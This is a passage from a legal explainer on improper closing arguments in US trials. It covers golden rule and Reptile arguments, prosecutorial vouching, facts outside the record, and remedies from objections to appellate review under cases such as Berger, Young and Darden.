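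The Second and Eleventh Circuits also permit golden rule arguments about liability. Randall supports their position but admits that the two courts added little reasoning of their own. The Fifth Circuit had ruled only on the facts before it, but later courts treated its decision as a general permission. In 2018 a losing party asked the Second Circuit to extend the ban to liability, and the court declined (Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, 2018).

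The Third Circuit rejected the distinction in 1988. It saw "no rational basis" for stopping a plaintiff from using the argument on damages while letting a defendant use it on liability, since both uses risk undue sympathy. The court in *Caudle* agreed. In 1985, the Seventh Circuit had already refused to make an exception for arguments about a witness's credibility.

Delaware's supreme court came close to the same position in *Delaware Olds, Inc. v. Dixon* (Duffy, 1976), an assault case brought by a man who had lost the sight of one eye. The trial judge had ordered a new trial on damages alone because the plaintiff's lawyer asked jurors to take his client's place. The supreme court extended the new trial to liability because the remarks were closely connected to the evidence on that issue too. In *Whitehead v. Food Max* (Barksdale, 1998), a suit over an abduction from a Kmart parking lot,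 the Fifth Circuit set aside a $3.4 million award because the closing argument had inflamed the jury, but it let the finding of liability stand.

The Third Circuit's complaint about fairness is a good one, because in *Burrage*, *Shultz* and the Eleventh Circuit's leading case, the permission benefited the defendant's lawyer. But the pattern has a reason besides favouritism, since jurors in a negligence case have to judge what the defendant did, usually with the disadvantage of knowing how badly it turned out.

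### What a lawyer may ask instead

The officers in *Caudle* defended their lawyer's first two questions as explanations of the law. Under a 2006 Supreme Court decision, an employer's response to a complaint counts as retaliation only if a reasonable employee would find it materially adverse, meaning that it might well discourage the employee from complaining. "Wouldn't you think twice?" is very close to that test, but Judge Henderson held that the standard is objective and that the lawyer had asked each juror how he himself would feel. The lawyer would probably have been within the rules if she had asked whether a reasonable officer would think twice.

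Randall thinks this distinction means little in practice. Courts give jurors very little guidance on what is reasonable. In Michigan's standard negligence instruction, the judge tells jurors that the law does not say what a reasonably careful person would do, and adds, "That is for you to decide." Jurors can hardly decide that without drawing on their own experience, so a lawyer who says "you" may only be describing what they would do anyway.

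He is right about how jurors probably begin, but the lawyer's wording can still affect what they conclude. A timid juror who is asked what a reasonable officer would do can take into account that most people are braver than she is. If the lawyer asks what she would do, she judges the officer by her own timidity.

Courts also let lawyers appeal to jurors' common sense and experience. In *Delaware Olds*, the court expected jurors to use both, and objected only to "an emotional identification with a party". In *United States v. Aaron Davis*, the Third Circuit, which is strict about golden rule arguments, rejected a fraud defendant's claim that a prosecutor had made one by urging jurors to use common sense, and affirmed his conviction. The remark concerned whether Davis had deliberately avoided learning the truth, which jurors have to infer from how people ordinarily behave.

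Remarks that hint at a change of places are the hardest to classify. In a 2008 Illinois case in the digest from Indiana University, a lawyer asked who would trade places with a pedestrian killed by a truck. The appeals court found nothing wrong because the question did not refer to the jurors. Florida courts look beyond the literal wording. In a 2010 case cited by UT Law CLE, a publisher of course materials for lawyers, an appeals court ordered a new trial after a lawyer said that "we can't feel" the plaintiff's pain and invited jurors to imagine it. He also said that scars are only tiny on somebody else's face. Florida's approach, which the California court also took with the briefcase, is harder to evade, but the Illinois approach makes it easier for a lawyer to tell in advance what is forbidden.

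### The Reptile method

Many plaintiffs' lawyers now use a method that gives jurors a personal interest in the verdict without asking them to imagine being anyone else. David Ball, a jury consultant, and Don Keenan, a trial lawyer, described it in their 2009 book *Reptile*, named after a supposedly reptilian part of the brain concerned with survival. According to a Kansas appeals court's 2018 summary, quoted in the law firm Winston & Strawn's guide for defendants, *Combating Reptilian Tactics*, the method assumes that jurors will award more money if they fear for their own safety, but not because of the law or pity. The lawyer therefore tries to persuade them that they are at risk and that a larger verdict will make their community safer.

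Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist. The cyclist's lawyer asks the company's safety manager to agree that drivers must never look at a phone while driving, and that doing so endangers everyone on the road. In closing, the lawyer says that the company broke a safety rule and that the jury now decides how safe the town's streets will be. The lawyer never mentions the jurors' own journeys home, but jurors can make that connection themselves.

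Defence lawyers see the Reptile method as a golden rule argument in another form. The FDCC article argues that the method depends on jurors putting themselves in the plaintiff's place and protecting themselves and their families from the same harm. However, lawyers who use the method tell jurors that they have a real stake in the case, rather than the imaginary one in a golden rule argument.

*The Reptile Theory* (2022), a survey of the case law, finds that defence motions against the method make three main complaints: that the plaintiff's safety rules replace the legal standard of care, that talk of protecting the community plays on jurors' emotions, and that the strategy evades the golden rule ban. The survey questions whether these motions have much basis, because negligence law is about safety, and says judges often wonder the same thing. Advocate's *"Reptile" under attack*, written for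 plaintiffs' lawyers, also defends arguments about safety as ordinary tort law.

This defence works for the part of the method that concerns the defendant's conduct. A widely accepted rule about phones is good evidence of what a careful driver does, and a driver owes that care to everyone nearby. A rule the lawyer made up for the trial is weaker evidence, since the law requires reasonable care, not the removal of every risk. But the defence doesn't justify the claim that the verdict will protect the town. Like a "send a message" argument, that claim has no bearing on whether the driver was careless.

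Recent rulings are mostly consistent with judges drawing that line, although judges don't always say so. Bexis (2019), who writes for the defence side, lists several pretrial orders restricting the method. A federal judge in California equated it with the golden rule argument, and one in Kentucky barred arguments that the jury should "send a message, protect the public, or punish". In *Allen v. Patel*, the plaintiff's lawyer told jurors that they had a rare chance "to defend our community" and that their power extended into the future to protect the innocent. The California Court of Appeal held that this was misconduct, separate from the briefcase story.

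A few months later, a federal appeals court reached a different result when it upheld a trial judge's finding that a plaintiff's lawyer had not committed misconduct by talking about roadway safety rules (Ninth Circuit, 2026). The two decisions are compatible on that point, because *Allen* condemned asking jurors to protect the community through their verdict, and a lawyer can discuss safety rules without doing that.

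The two courts' rulings are harder to reconcile on "conscience of the community" arguments. The Ninth Circuit relied on a 2024 precedent that permits them unless a lawyer specifically designs them to inflame the jury. The San Mateo County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings on Motions in Limine and Other Matters* (2026) barred any statement that the jury is the community's conscience or voice, along with Reptile and golden rule arguments. The judge refused a further request to bar vigorous closing argument.

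### What the ban protects

People often understand each other better when they imagine trading places. A juror who has never complained about a boss may need to picture herself at that meeting to see why an officer would keep quiet. If the ban existed to prevent this kind of understanding, it would make verdicts worse.

Lawyers can still describe in detail what happened to a person and how it felt, as the prosecutor in *State v. Fletcher* did when he asked jurors to imagine a murder victim's fear. The ban applies when a lawyer asks jurors to reason from what the plaintiff experienced to what they would want for themselves. Immanuel Kant identified the difficulty with this in 1785, when he remarked in a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that a criminal could use the golden rule to argue against the judge sentencing him, since the judge would not wish to be punished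 either. Both parties to a civil trial wish to win, so jurors could get an answer from the rule only by applying it to one of them, which would mean taking that party's side.

The ban on asking jurors to price an injury as if it were their own also makes damages more accurate, because evidence about the plaintiff is a better guide than jurors' guesses about themselves. This sometimes favours the plaintiff. A juror who shrugs off pain may undervalue the pain of a plaintiff who can't, and one who has never played an instrument may think little of a violinist's stiff finger.

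These reasons are much weaker when the jury is judging someone's conduct. Imagining the doctor's position in *Shultz* reminded jurors of what he could not yet have known, without telling them anything about what they would want. Randall would let the trial judge decide whether such an argument helps jurors apply the legal standard or only arouses sympathy. For questions of conduct, that seems better than a flat ban.

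His proposal relies on the lawyer stopping at the legal standard. The lawyer in *Caudle* first asked whether jurors would think twice about complaining, which was nearly the right legal question, but soon afterwards asked them to consider, in setting damages, what the same treatment would do to them. The risk that lawyers will go too far in this way is a practical reason for a flat ban, and probably a better one than the D.C. Circuit gave.

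## Why may a lawyer not vouch for a witness or add facts of their own?

A lawyer who vouches for a witness, or states a fact that nobody proved, is acting like a witness but can't be cross-examined or prosecuted for perjury. Courts therefore treat both vouching and added facts as unsworn testimony.

### *Berger v. United States*

Modern American law on both bans starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berger v. United States* (1935). The government charged Berger with conspiring with seven other people to pass counterfeit banknotes. The case against him depended on Katz, an accomplice with a long criminal record. Katz had pleaded guilty to conspiracy and testified on the understanding that prosecutors would drop his other charges. The jury convicted Berger only of the conspiracy.

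The prosecutor had started giving evidence of his own before his closing argument. While cross-examining Berger, he asked whether Berger had said to him in the hallway the day before, "You wait until I take the stand and I will take care of you." Berger denied it, and the prosecutor never tried to prove the conversation had taken place. But the jurors had heard about a threat from no source other than the prosecutor's question.

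The prosecutor went further in his closing argument. Goldie Goldstein, a prosecution witness, was supposed to identify Berger but apparently had trouble doing so. The prosecutor told the jurors that she was a woman "that I knew knew Berger and could identify him". He complained that the rules of the "game" had kept him from pointing at Berger and asking her whether he was the man. In effect, the prosecutor made the identification his witness hadn't, and the defence had no chance to ask him how he knew.

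Justice George Sutherland wrote that a prosecutor should pursue a case with vigour, and may strike "hard blows" but not "foul ones". Grant admires this as a statement of a prosecutor's purpose, but points out that it gives no way to tell which blows are foul. Sutherland's explanation of the danger is more useful. He wrote that jurors generally trust prosecutors to be fair, so when a prosecutor claims to know something personally, jurors can give that claim great weight against the defendant when they should give it none.

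The appeals court had criticised the prosecutor but thought the trial fair enough. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial, largely because the case against Berger was weak. Jurors would probably convict on overwhelming evidence whatever the prosecutor claimed to know, but an official's assurance may be what persuades them when the other evidence is mostly the word of someone like Katz. Sutherland said the Court might have decided differently if the evidence had been strong. He also stressed that the misconduct was persistent and that the trial judge had responded too mildly for the Court to assume the jurors had disregarded it.

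### Personal assurances and unseen information

The definition of vouching used in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Weatherspoon* (2005) covers both personal assurances that a witness is truthful and hints that information the jury has not seen supports the witness. It describes a prosecutor's personal assurance as "placing the prestige of the government behind a witness".

Las Vegas police stopped a car and found a loaded handgun under the front passenger seat, where Kendrick Weatherspoon had been sitting. As a convicted felon, he could not legally possess it. Neither officer had seen him with the gun, and the forensic evidence was inconclusive. The driver, Vaneshia Taylor, wrote in a statement that night that Weatherspoon had dropped the gun and slid it under the seat. She later took this back, saying the officers had threatened to charge her and she had feared losing custody of her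 children. Donald Harris, a back-seat passenger, wrote that he had seen the gun in Weatherspoon's waistband. He admitted at trial that he had given his statement in return for not being arrested on outstanding warrants. The officers denied improperly pressuring either witness.

The jury therefore had to decide whom to believe, and the prosecutor gave his own opinion. He called one of the officers a "credible police officer", and the judge told him not to vouch. In rebuttal, he told the jurors that the officers "came in here and told you the truth", and that the officers would be risking their jobs, their pensions and a perjury charge if they lied. He said he didn't believe Taylor's claim about the threats, and he said three times in one sentence that Harris had told the truth.

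The Ninth Circuit found all of these remarks improper. It ordered a new trial because of them and because the prosecutor had also told jurors that a conviction would protect the community. As in *Berger*, the weakness of the prosecution's case counted in the defendant's favour.

The remark about pensions is the clearest example of unseen information. The prosecutor assumed that police departments find out when officers lie and punish them for it, but had proved neither. Grant, who is otherwise very critical of the vouching rule, agrees that such remarks are improper. To answer such a remark fairly, the defence would need evidence about how often officers lose their pensions for lying, which would turn the trial into an inquiry into police discipline.

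The remarks about Taylor and Harris were harder to condemn, because the prosecutor did not claim to know anything the jurors didn't. Judge Shadur, writing for the majority, reduced them to the argument that jurors should believe a witness because the prosecutor does. He objected to that inference because a prosecutor's belief is not evidence, and deciding whom to believe is the jury's job.

Judge Stephen Trott, who dissented in part, thought the majority had mistaken ordinary argument for vouching. The defence had been calling the government's witnesses liars, so the prosecutor was bound to say that they were credible. The prosecutor's comment about Taylor also came after a long review of the evidence, in which he noted, for example, that she accepted everything in her written statement except the line about the gun, and that she had never told the grand jury about the threats. Trott relied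 on *Lawn v. United States* (1958), in which a prosecutor had told jurors that "we vouch" for two witnesses "because we think they are telling the truth". The Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with this, since the prosecutor had not hinted at any knowledge beyond the testimony.

Trott is persuasive about "credible police officer", a passing label that gave the jurors almost nothing to rely on. He is less persuasive about Harris, because the prosecutor told the jurors three times that Harris was truthful. Whatever reasons came before or after, the jurors knew what the government thought of him.

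Prosecutors can also invoke someone else's authority to support a witness. Trott quoted a 1992 case in which a prosecutor assured jurors that the judge would not have let him do anything wrong. The appeals court reversed the conviction because the prosecutor had used the prestige of both the judge and the government to support his witness.

### *United States v. Young*

The majority in *Weatherspoon* thought the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Young* (1985) had made *Lawn* out of date. Billy Young, the vice president of a Texas oil company, had a contract to supply a refinery with crude oil. More than half of what his company delivered in 1977, about 117,000 barrels, was cheaper fuel oil falsely certified as crude. Young admitted he had knowingly delivered fuel oil, but said he thought he could legitimately certify it as crude. The main issue was therefore whether he had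 intended to defraud anyone.

In closing, Young's lawyer accused the prosecution of trying to poison the jurors' minds and hinted that it had hidden evidence. Then he pointed at the prosecutors' table and said that nobody in the courtroom, "including those sitting at this table", thought Young had intended to defraud the refinery.

The prosecutor did not object. In rebuttal he told the jurors, "Well, I was sitting there and I think he was." He added that Young's company had made 85 cents on every barrel and that Young had received one per cent of the profit. He said he was giving his personal impressions because the defence had asked for them. Later he said jurors who found honour and integrity in Young's conduct would not be doing their job. The jury convicted Young of mail fraud and making false statements, but acquitted him of transporting stolen property.

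The U.S. Supreme Court held that both lawyers had behaved improperly. The defence lawyer had made a factual claim about the prosecutors' private beliefs. No witness had described those beliefs, and the prosecutors could not take the stand to deny the claim. The prosecutor responded with his own opinion when he should have objected and asked the judge to correct the claim.

Chief Justice Warren Burger named two dangers when a prosecutor vouches for a witness or gives a personal opinion. Jurors may think the prosecutor knows of evidence they haven't heard, in which case the defendant is no longer being tried only on the evidence in court. *Lawn* had dealt only with this danger. The prosecutor's opinion also carries "the imprimatur of the Government", so jurors may trust the government's judgement over their own, even when the prosecutor hides nothing and refers only to the record.

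The imprimatur problem is specific to prosecutors, since defence lawyers and lawyers in civil cases speak for private clients. But Rule 3.4(e) and similar rules ban those lawyers from giving personal opinions too. The ABA's commentary, which Burger quoted, calls such opinions "unsworn, unchecked testimony", an objection that applies to any lawyer. It also says they undermine the detachment a lawyer should keep from the client's cause.

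Burger thought neither danger had done much harm in Young's case. The prosecutor had tied his opinion to the evidence about profits, and the jurors would have understood that he was defending his own integrity. The evidence of intent was also overwhelming. The convictions stood because the defence had not objected, and the error was not serious enough for an appeals court to correct without an objection.

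Justice William Brennan, in a partial dissent that two other justices joined, pointed to a remark the majority had passed over. The defence had suggested that nobody would come after the refinery for money it had received. The prosecutor replied that "my experience in these matters" showed otherwise. No one had testified about his experience, so this remark relied on information from outside the trial. Brennan was right, and the remark contradicts Burger's conclusion that the prosecutor did not imply any outside knowledge. Brennan also doubted that the evidence was overwhelming, because the jury had acquitted Young on one charge.

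### "I believe" and "I submit"

A prosecutor may not say "I believe the witness" but must still be able to argue that the witness is believable. Courts have tried to distinguish the two by their wording, but the results Grant has collected are discouraging.

In *United States v. Nersesian* (1987), the Second Circuit criticised a prosecutor for phrases such as "I believe on the basis of what you've heard" and recommended "you are free to conclude" and "it is submitted that" instead. "I submit" was apparently still wrong. The First Circuit once criticised a prosecutor for saying "I think" the defendant had been proved guilty, and said that "the government submits" would have been fine.

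Correcting "I think" to "the government submits" makes little sense if the worry is that jurors will defer to the government. It replaces one lawyer's view with a statement in the name of the institution whose prestige is supposed to be the problem. The new wording does sound less like a personal assurance, but a juror who would trust the prosecutor's opinion has no obvious reason to trust it less in this form.

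The Eighth Circuit has moved away from rules about wording. In 1991 it condemned "I submit" as a thinly disguised personal opinion. In 2004 it found no plain error when a prosecutor used the phrase eighteen times. In 2009 it held that such phrases are improper only if they suggest special knowledge, guarantee that a witness is truthful or express a personal opinion on credibility.

Courts also disagree about the word "liar". The First Circuit bans prosecutors from calling a defendant or defence witness a liar, and in 2018 it disapproved of a prosecutor calling a defendant's testimony "malarkey". The Second Circuit permits "lie" if the prosecutor is arguing about disputed facts and the language isn't inflammatory. The Eighth Circuit accepted a prosecutor's statement in a fraud trial that the defendant "exhibits all the signs of a liar".

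Two states went much further. In a 1993 fraud case, Maine's highest court overturned a conviction after counting 41 uses of "lie", "lying" and "liar" in the prosecutor's closing argument. The court held that the accusation was improper even though the prosecutor had based it on the evidence. The ruling and two others from the same period led one Maine district attorney to ask, "what can we say?"

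In the Kansas case *State v. Pabst* (2000), a man admitted shooting his fiancée but said it was an accident. The prosecutor told the jurors, "I look into each one of your eyes and I tell you he lied." After the judge sustained an objection, the prosecutor changed this to "The State tells you he lied", and the judge let him continue. The Kansas Supreme Court ordered a new trial and held that lawyers may not comment on a witness's credibility at all. Yet the jury could hardly reach a verdict without deciding whether to believe the defendant's account. Kansas courts have had trouble applying the rule since. In 2013, for example, a state appeals court allowed a prosecutor to tell jurors that they should believe the children who had testified.

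### Witnesses who have promised to tell the truth

Sometimes the evidence itself contains an assurance that a witness is truthful. Prosecutors often need testimony from people who took part in the crime, and offer them leniency in return. The written agreement usually requires the witness to testify truthfully. Trehan (2014) reports in *An "Unfortunate Bit of Legal Jargon"* that about 12 per cent of defendants sentenced in federal courts in 2012 had cooperated with the government.

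When a witness makes a second promise to tell the truth, beyond the oath every witness takes, jurors may treat it as an implied guarantee that the testimony is true. They may assume that prosecutors can tell whether the witness kept the promise and wouldn't have called a witness who broke it.

In *United States v. Roberts*, a 1980 Ninth Circuit case about an attempt to bomb a federal building, the prosecutor said that the main witness would again face a murder charge, and probably the gas chamber, if he lied. He also said that a police detective had sat in the courtroom during the testimony to make sure the witness told the truth. The appeals court reversed the conviction. The prosecutor had turned the witness's promise to tell the truth into a claim that the police had checked his testimony.

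Most agreements come up less dramatically, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about when jurors may hear of the promise. Trehan found in 2014 that eight circuits let prosecutors introduce the whole agreement at any point. The Second and Eleventh made them wait until the defence had attacked the witness's credibility. The Ninth was hard to predict, because it held in 1993 that a question about whether an agreement required truthful testimony was not vouching, but said in 2012 that a similar exchange might be.

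In *United States v. Hansen* (2006), the First Circuit took the permissive view far enough to allow a prosecutor to say of an accomplice, "His deal here is to tell the truth", and then argue that he had done precisely that, because the agreement was in evidence. Even permissive courts usually stop prosecutors from suggesting that they can verify the testimony, such as by mentioning that the witness agreed to take a lie detector test. The Seventh Circuit has also warned against repetition, after a trial with nine cooperating witnesses whose agreements each mentioned truthfulness five times.

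Trehan argues that the Supreme Court should adopt the permissive rule everywhere, because its vouching cases concerned what prosecutors said, not the terms of an agreement. A better reason to let jurors see the whole agreement is that it often helps the defence. A typical agreement lets the government decide "in its sole discretion" whether the witness has been truthful. A witness who wants a shorter sentence therefore has to satisfy the prosecutor, and may do so by saying what the prosecutor already believes. Jurors who learn only that the witness promised to be truthful miss this incentive, which the defence lawyer could point out if they had the whole agreement.

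### Facts from outside the record

Lawyers who add facts in closing argument do so in several ways, and the objection to each is slightly different.

An invented fact has no support, like the other two robberies that the prosecutor in the corner-shop case mentioned without evidence. Excluded evidence may well be true, but a judge may have kept it out because jurors would give it too much weight, as with a defendant's earlier crimes. A lawyer who mentions it in closing defeats that ruling and leaves the other side no chance to respond with evidence. Grant would forbid this even when the other lawyer's argument seems to call for it.

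Misquoted testimony is harder for jurors to notice because it resembles something they really heard. In *Berger*, the defendant testified during cross-examination that a man named Godby had threatened to give him "the works". The prosecutor kept asking whether Berger was going to give *him* the works, as though Berger had made the threat. Judges usually tell jurors to rely on their own memory when it differs from a lawyer's account, as the judge did in Weatherspoon's trial. That may be difficult after a long trial, especially if the change is small.

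Lawyers don't need evidence for what everyone knows. In the corner-shop case, the defence lawyer could remind jurors that it gets dark early in December, but could not tell them that the street lamp outside the shop was broken that night, because a witness could have confirmed or denied that. The distinction is harder to draw when a claim is widely believed but uncertain. Grant describes a 1989 Massachusetts case in which a prosecutor argued roughly that police officers have too much real work to invent cases. Many people would agree, but the court found the argument improper because it relied on the city's drug problem and not on evidence about the defendant.

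A line from Shakespeare or the Bible is usually acceptable because nobody takes it as a statement of fact about the case. If jurors have heard evidence that a business partner schemed, a lawyer who compares the partner to Iago is describing that evidence. Without such evidence, the comparison would be improper because it would be an unsupported accusation.

Harris's testimony in *Weatherspoon* shows how close a proper argument can be to an improper one. Harris testified that he saw a gun in Weatherspoon's waistband when he got into the car. The prosecutor could argue from this testimony that it was the gun the police found, and that Weatherspoon had pushed it under the seat when they stopped the car. No one had to see every step, because the timing and location support the conclusion.

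The prosecutor also pointed out that Harris, who was not a felon, could legally have had the gun himself, suggesting that he had no need to blame someone else. The inference is doubtful, because Harris had admitted that his statement kept him from being arrested on his warrants. But it has some basis in the record, and the defence could use the same record to attack it, so a judge would probably leave it to the jury.

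Suppose the prosecutor had added that Harris told him the same story in private, before anyone mentioned the warrants. This would have been much more convincing than the argument about legal ownership, but it would have been forbidden. Jurors would have had only the prosecutor's word that the conversation took place, and no way to find out what Harris had said or why.

### Should closing argument mirror the trial?

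Grant thinks courts should abolish the separate rule against personal opinions. He argues that almost everything a prosecutor says in closing is an opinion, because drawing a conclusion from evidence means giving one. Jurors also know that the prosecutor thinks the defendant is guilty, and changing "I submit" to "it is submitted" won't make them forget it. Another rule already forbids remarks that bring in outside facts. He sees little harm in remarks that don't, and courts that find them improper seldom overturn the conviction. He concludes that the rule has become a code of good manners that judges enforce after the trial.

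He proposes instead that closing argument mirror the trial. A lawyer could argue from any fact in evidence and any law the judge will give the jury, but from nothing else. A prosecutor could say that a defendant lied if the evidence showed it, but could not mention an officer's pension unless a witness had testified about it. Appeals courts would ask only whether a prosecutor had gone outside the trial or used the government's prestige to strengthen the case, and trial judges would deal with rudeness as they saw fit.

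Grant would apply the same principle to defence lawyers who hint that jurors should acquit even if the evidence proves guilt. A lawyer might complain that the government has gone after a "little fish" and let the bigger ones go. The prosecutor usually can't answer, because the reasons for charging one person and not another are not in evidence. Grant would have judges stop such arguments. If a judge allowed one, he thinks the prosecution should be able to present evidence in reply, perhaps including the defendant's criminal record. He expects most judges would see how unmanageable this would be and keep the whole subject out.

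The proposal works very well for added facts. Goldstein's supposed knowledge, the pensions and the prosecutor's "experience" in Young's trial all fail the test, and each lawyer could have known this before speaking. The proposal is also a sensible response to the rulings on wording, because a new trial is a harsh remedy for saying "I think", which people naturally say in an unscripted speech.

The problem of prestige remains, however. Grant still aims to stop prosecutors from lending the government's authority to a witness, and "I believe Harris" does that to some degree even if every fact in the speech is in evidence. Judges would still have to decide how much of this to allow. Grant's point that jurors already know what the prosecutor believes weakens the case for a new trial, but it doesn't give the prosecutor a good reason to state that belief.

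It is more useful to ask whether the lawyer gives jurors a reason they can check than which pronoun the lawyer uses. If a lawyer says "I think Harris is truthful, because he wrote the same thing that night", jurors can look at what he wrote. "Harris told you the truth, and the government stands behind him" avoids the word "I" but gives them nothing to examine. By this test, Trott was right to read the remark about Taylor in context, and the majority was right about the "therefore" when a lawyer's belief is the only reason given.

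Mirroring also allows some misleading statements, a gap that Grant's examples do not show. Suppose the judge excludes a confession because the police obtained it illegally. In closing, the defence lawyer tells the jurors that they have heard no witness say that the defendant admitted the crime. The statement matches the record, but it would lead any juror to believe that the defendant never confessed, which the lawyer knows is false.

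## What happens when a lawyer breaks the rules?

The opposing lawyer may object to an improper argument within seconds. The judge can tell jurors to ignore the remark or can end the trial, and an appeals court can order a new one. Judges usually want stronger proof of harm before using the later remedies, which take more time and money. Much more rarely, the lawyer may face an ethics complaint years later.

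### Objections and curative instructions

The opposing lawyer normally has to object right away. If the judge sustains the objection, the speaker has to stop, but the jurors have still heard the remark. The opposing lawyer can therefore also ask for a curative instruction, in which the judge tells the jury to disregard it.

Objecting can annoy jurors and draw their attention to the remark. One of the defence lawyers in *Darden v. Wainwright* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1986) later testified that he had kept quiet on purpose. He knew the prosecutor from other trials and expected him to become more vehement if nobody interrupted. He hoped the prosecutor would go far enough to get the conviction reversed, but the conviction stood. Courts insist on prompt objections partly to discourage this tactic, since a lawyer could otherwise stay silent about an error and raise it only after a guilty verdict.

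A judge can also step in without an objection, as Chief Justice Stone thought the judge in *Viereck* should have done. In North Carolina, if nobody objected at trial, the appeals court asks whether the remark was so grossly improper that the judge should have intervened anyway.

Appeals courts presume that jurors obey curative instructions. SC Lawyers Weekly (2026) describes a recent Fourth Circuit case in which a witness improperly testified that the defendant's uncle had "heard" he was the killer. The trial judge immediately told the jury to disregard this, and the appeals court held that a brief, vague statement followed by a strong instruction did not require a new jury. The presumption is a legal rule that doesn't depend on evidence about how jurors behave.

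### Mistrial

If an instruction can't repair the damage, the judge may declare a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict. The case usually starts again with a new jury. Witnesses have to testify again, and the side that followed the rules may have to start over even though it was winning.

Appeals courts give trial judges a lot of freedom over this decision. Brock Beeman, convicted of mailing threatening letters to a prosecutor and an investigator, argued that the judge should have declared a mistrial over an improper remark in the prosecutor's closing argument. The Fourth Circuit (2025) explained that it would ask whether the judge had acted arbitrarily, not whether it would have made the same decision. Appeals courts defer partly because the trial judge heard the lawyer's tone and watched the jurors' reactions, which a transcript can't show.

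A mistrial is also the strongest remedy against a defence lawyer, because the state can't appeal an acquittal. In *Arizona v. Washington* (1978), a defence lawyer told jurors in his opening statement that prosecutors had hidden evidence at an earlier trial. The judge declared a mistrial over the defendant's objection, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a retrial.

### The two questions on appeal

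An appeals court asks whether a remark was improper and, separately, whether it was prejudicial, meaning that it harmed the fairness or outcome of the trial. The court normally overturns a conviction only if the remark was both.

Some appeals fail because the court finds the remark proper. According to Law360's *Fla. Panel Finds No Error In Murder Trial Closing Arguments*, a Florida appeals court saw nothing improper in a prosecutor telling jurors that a defendant was "no longer presumed innocent". The ruling was generous to the prosecutor, because the presumption lasts until the jury decides the case. But the remark could also be read as claiming that the evidence had overcome the presumption, which a prosecutor may argue.

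A court can also skip the question of whether a remark was improper if it thinks the remark did no harm. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2026), a murder case, the prosecutor explained the legal idea of "heat of passion" using the example of a husband who kills his unfaithful wife without thinking. The court held that the example was harmless even if improper, but it reversed the murder conviction because of a mistake in the jury instructions. Skipping the question saves judges work but leaves prosecutors unsure whether they may use the same example again.

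How much harm a court requires depends on whether the defence objected and on which court is reviewing the trial. These are the main tests in federal courts:

| Situation | What the court asks | Who has to persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| The defence objected, and the remark broke an ordinary rule | Did the remark substantially sway the verdict? | The government, that it did not |
| The defence objected, and the remark violated a constitutional right, such as the right to silence | Is it clear beyond a reasonable doubt that the remark did not contribute to the verdict? | The government, that it is clear |
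| The defence did not object | Was there an obvious error that may well have changed the outcome and that seriously damages the fairness or reputation of the courts? | The defendant, that there was |
| A state prisoner challenges the conviction in federal court | Did the remark make the whole trial unfair? | The prisoner, that it did |

If the defence did not object, the appeals court can correct only plain error, which is an obvious and serious mistake. Phillips's prosecutor referred twice in one sentence to a belief that Phillips was guilty, but the Tenth Circuit held that these references were not *plainly* improper. Disagreement among courts over "I believe" and "I submit" therefore helps prosecutors, because it makes errors involving these phrases hard to call obvious.

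The plain error rule makes sense when a judge could have fixed the problem in seconds if the defense lawyer had objected. But it is harsher on defendants than this reasoning suggests, because they rarely decide when to object, yet they bear the consequences.

### Invited response

Appeals courts also consider what provoked an improper remark. In *United States v. Young*, the prosecutor gave his opinion of Young's guilt after the defence lawyer had claimed to know what the prosecutors privately thought. Under the invited response rule, a court looks at both lawyers' remarks together. If the prosecutor's reply did no more than "right the scale", the conviction stands.

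The rule's name is misleading, because an improper remark is still improper when the other side invited it. The invitation matters only in judging how prejudicial the remark was, since jurors who have heard an exaggerated attack may give less weight to an exaggerated reply. But if the conviction stands, the prosecutor may not care much about this distinction.

### *Donnelly v. DeChristoforo*

The constitutional limit on closing argument is much looser than the ordinary rules. The U.S. Supreme Court set it in *Donnelly v. DeChristoforo* (1974). Massachusetts police had stopped a car and found a dead man and two guns inside. DeChristoforo, who said he had been an innocent passenger, was tried for first-degree murder with another man, Gagliardi. Just before closing arguments, Gagliardi pleaded guilty to second-degree murder, and the judge told the jurors about the plea.

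In closing argument, the prosecutor said that the defence claimed to want an acquittal but really hoped for a conviction for "something a little less than first-degree murder". The defence lawyer objected immediately and later asked for an instruction. The judge repeated the remark to the jurors, said there was no evidence for it, and told them to consider the case as if nobody had said it.

A federal appeals court thought this was not enough. Jurors who had just learned of Gagliardi's plea might conclude that DeChristoforo had also tried to plead guilty and that the state had refused. A prosecutor would know about such an offer, so jurors could think the remark was based on information they hadn't seen. That conclusion would also have been false, because both sides agreed that DeChristoforo had never sought a plea.

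The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three. DeChristoforo was challenging a state conviction through habeas corpus, a procedure that lets prisoners ask a court to decide whether their detention is lawful. Justice Rehnquist wrote that federal appeals courts can hold the federal trials they supervise to a higher standard. In a state case, they can ask only whether the remark "so infected the trial with unfairness" that the conviction denied the defendant due process, the fair procedure the Constitution guarantees.

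Rehnquist thought this remark was too ambiguous and too brief to do that, especially after the judge's instruction. Lawyers improvise in closing argument, he wrote, so courts should not lightly assume that a prosecutor intended an unclear remark to have its most damaging meaning or that jurors took it that way. He contrasted the case with *Miller v. Pate* (1967), where prosecutors had repeatedly described a pair of undershorts as stained with blood when they knew the stains were paint.

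The judge's instruction is the best argument for this result, since the judge identified the exact remark and rejected it. The remark's ambiguity is a weaker argument, because a hint can be harder to answer than an open accusation. DeChristoforo's lawyer could hardly have denied a failed plea offer without suggesting the idea to jurors who had missed the hint.

### *Darden v. Wainwright*

The prosecutors' remarks in *Darden* were unambiguous. In September 1973 a man robbed a furniture store near Lakeland, Florida, killed the owner's husband and shot a neighbour, a 16-year-old boy, three times. Willie Darden, a prisoner on weekend furlough, crashed a car a few miles away within minutes of the murder. Police found a revolver near the crash, and its chambers matched the shots fired at the store, including one misfire. The owner and the boy identified Darden.

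One prosecutor told the jurors he would be convinced of Darden's guilt for the rest of his life. The other called Darden an "animal" who should not be out of his cell without a leash. He wished he could see Darden "with no face, blown away by a shotgun", and wished that Darden had died in the crash or shot himself. The defence objected only after the last of these remarks, and the judge overruled the objection.

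The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that the argument deserved the condemnation it had received from every court, but held that it did not make the trial fundamentally unfair. He gave several reasons:

- The prosecutors did not manipulate or misstate the evidence.
- They did not interfere with a specific right, such as the right to a lawyer or the right to silence.
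- Much of what they said responded to the defence's first speech, which had already called the killer an animal.
- The judge told the jurors several times to decide on the evidence and that argument was not evidence.
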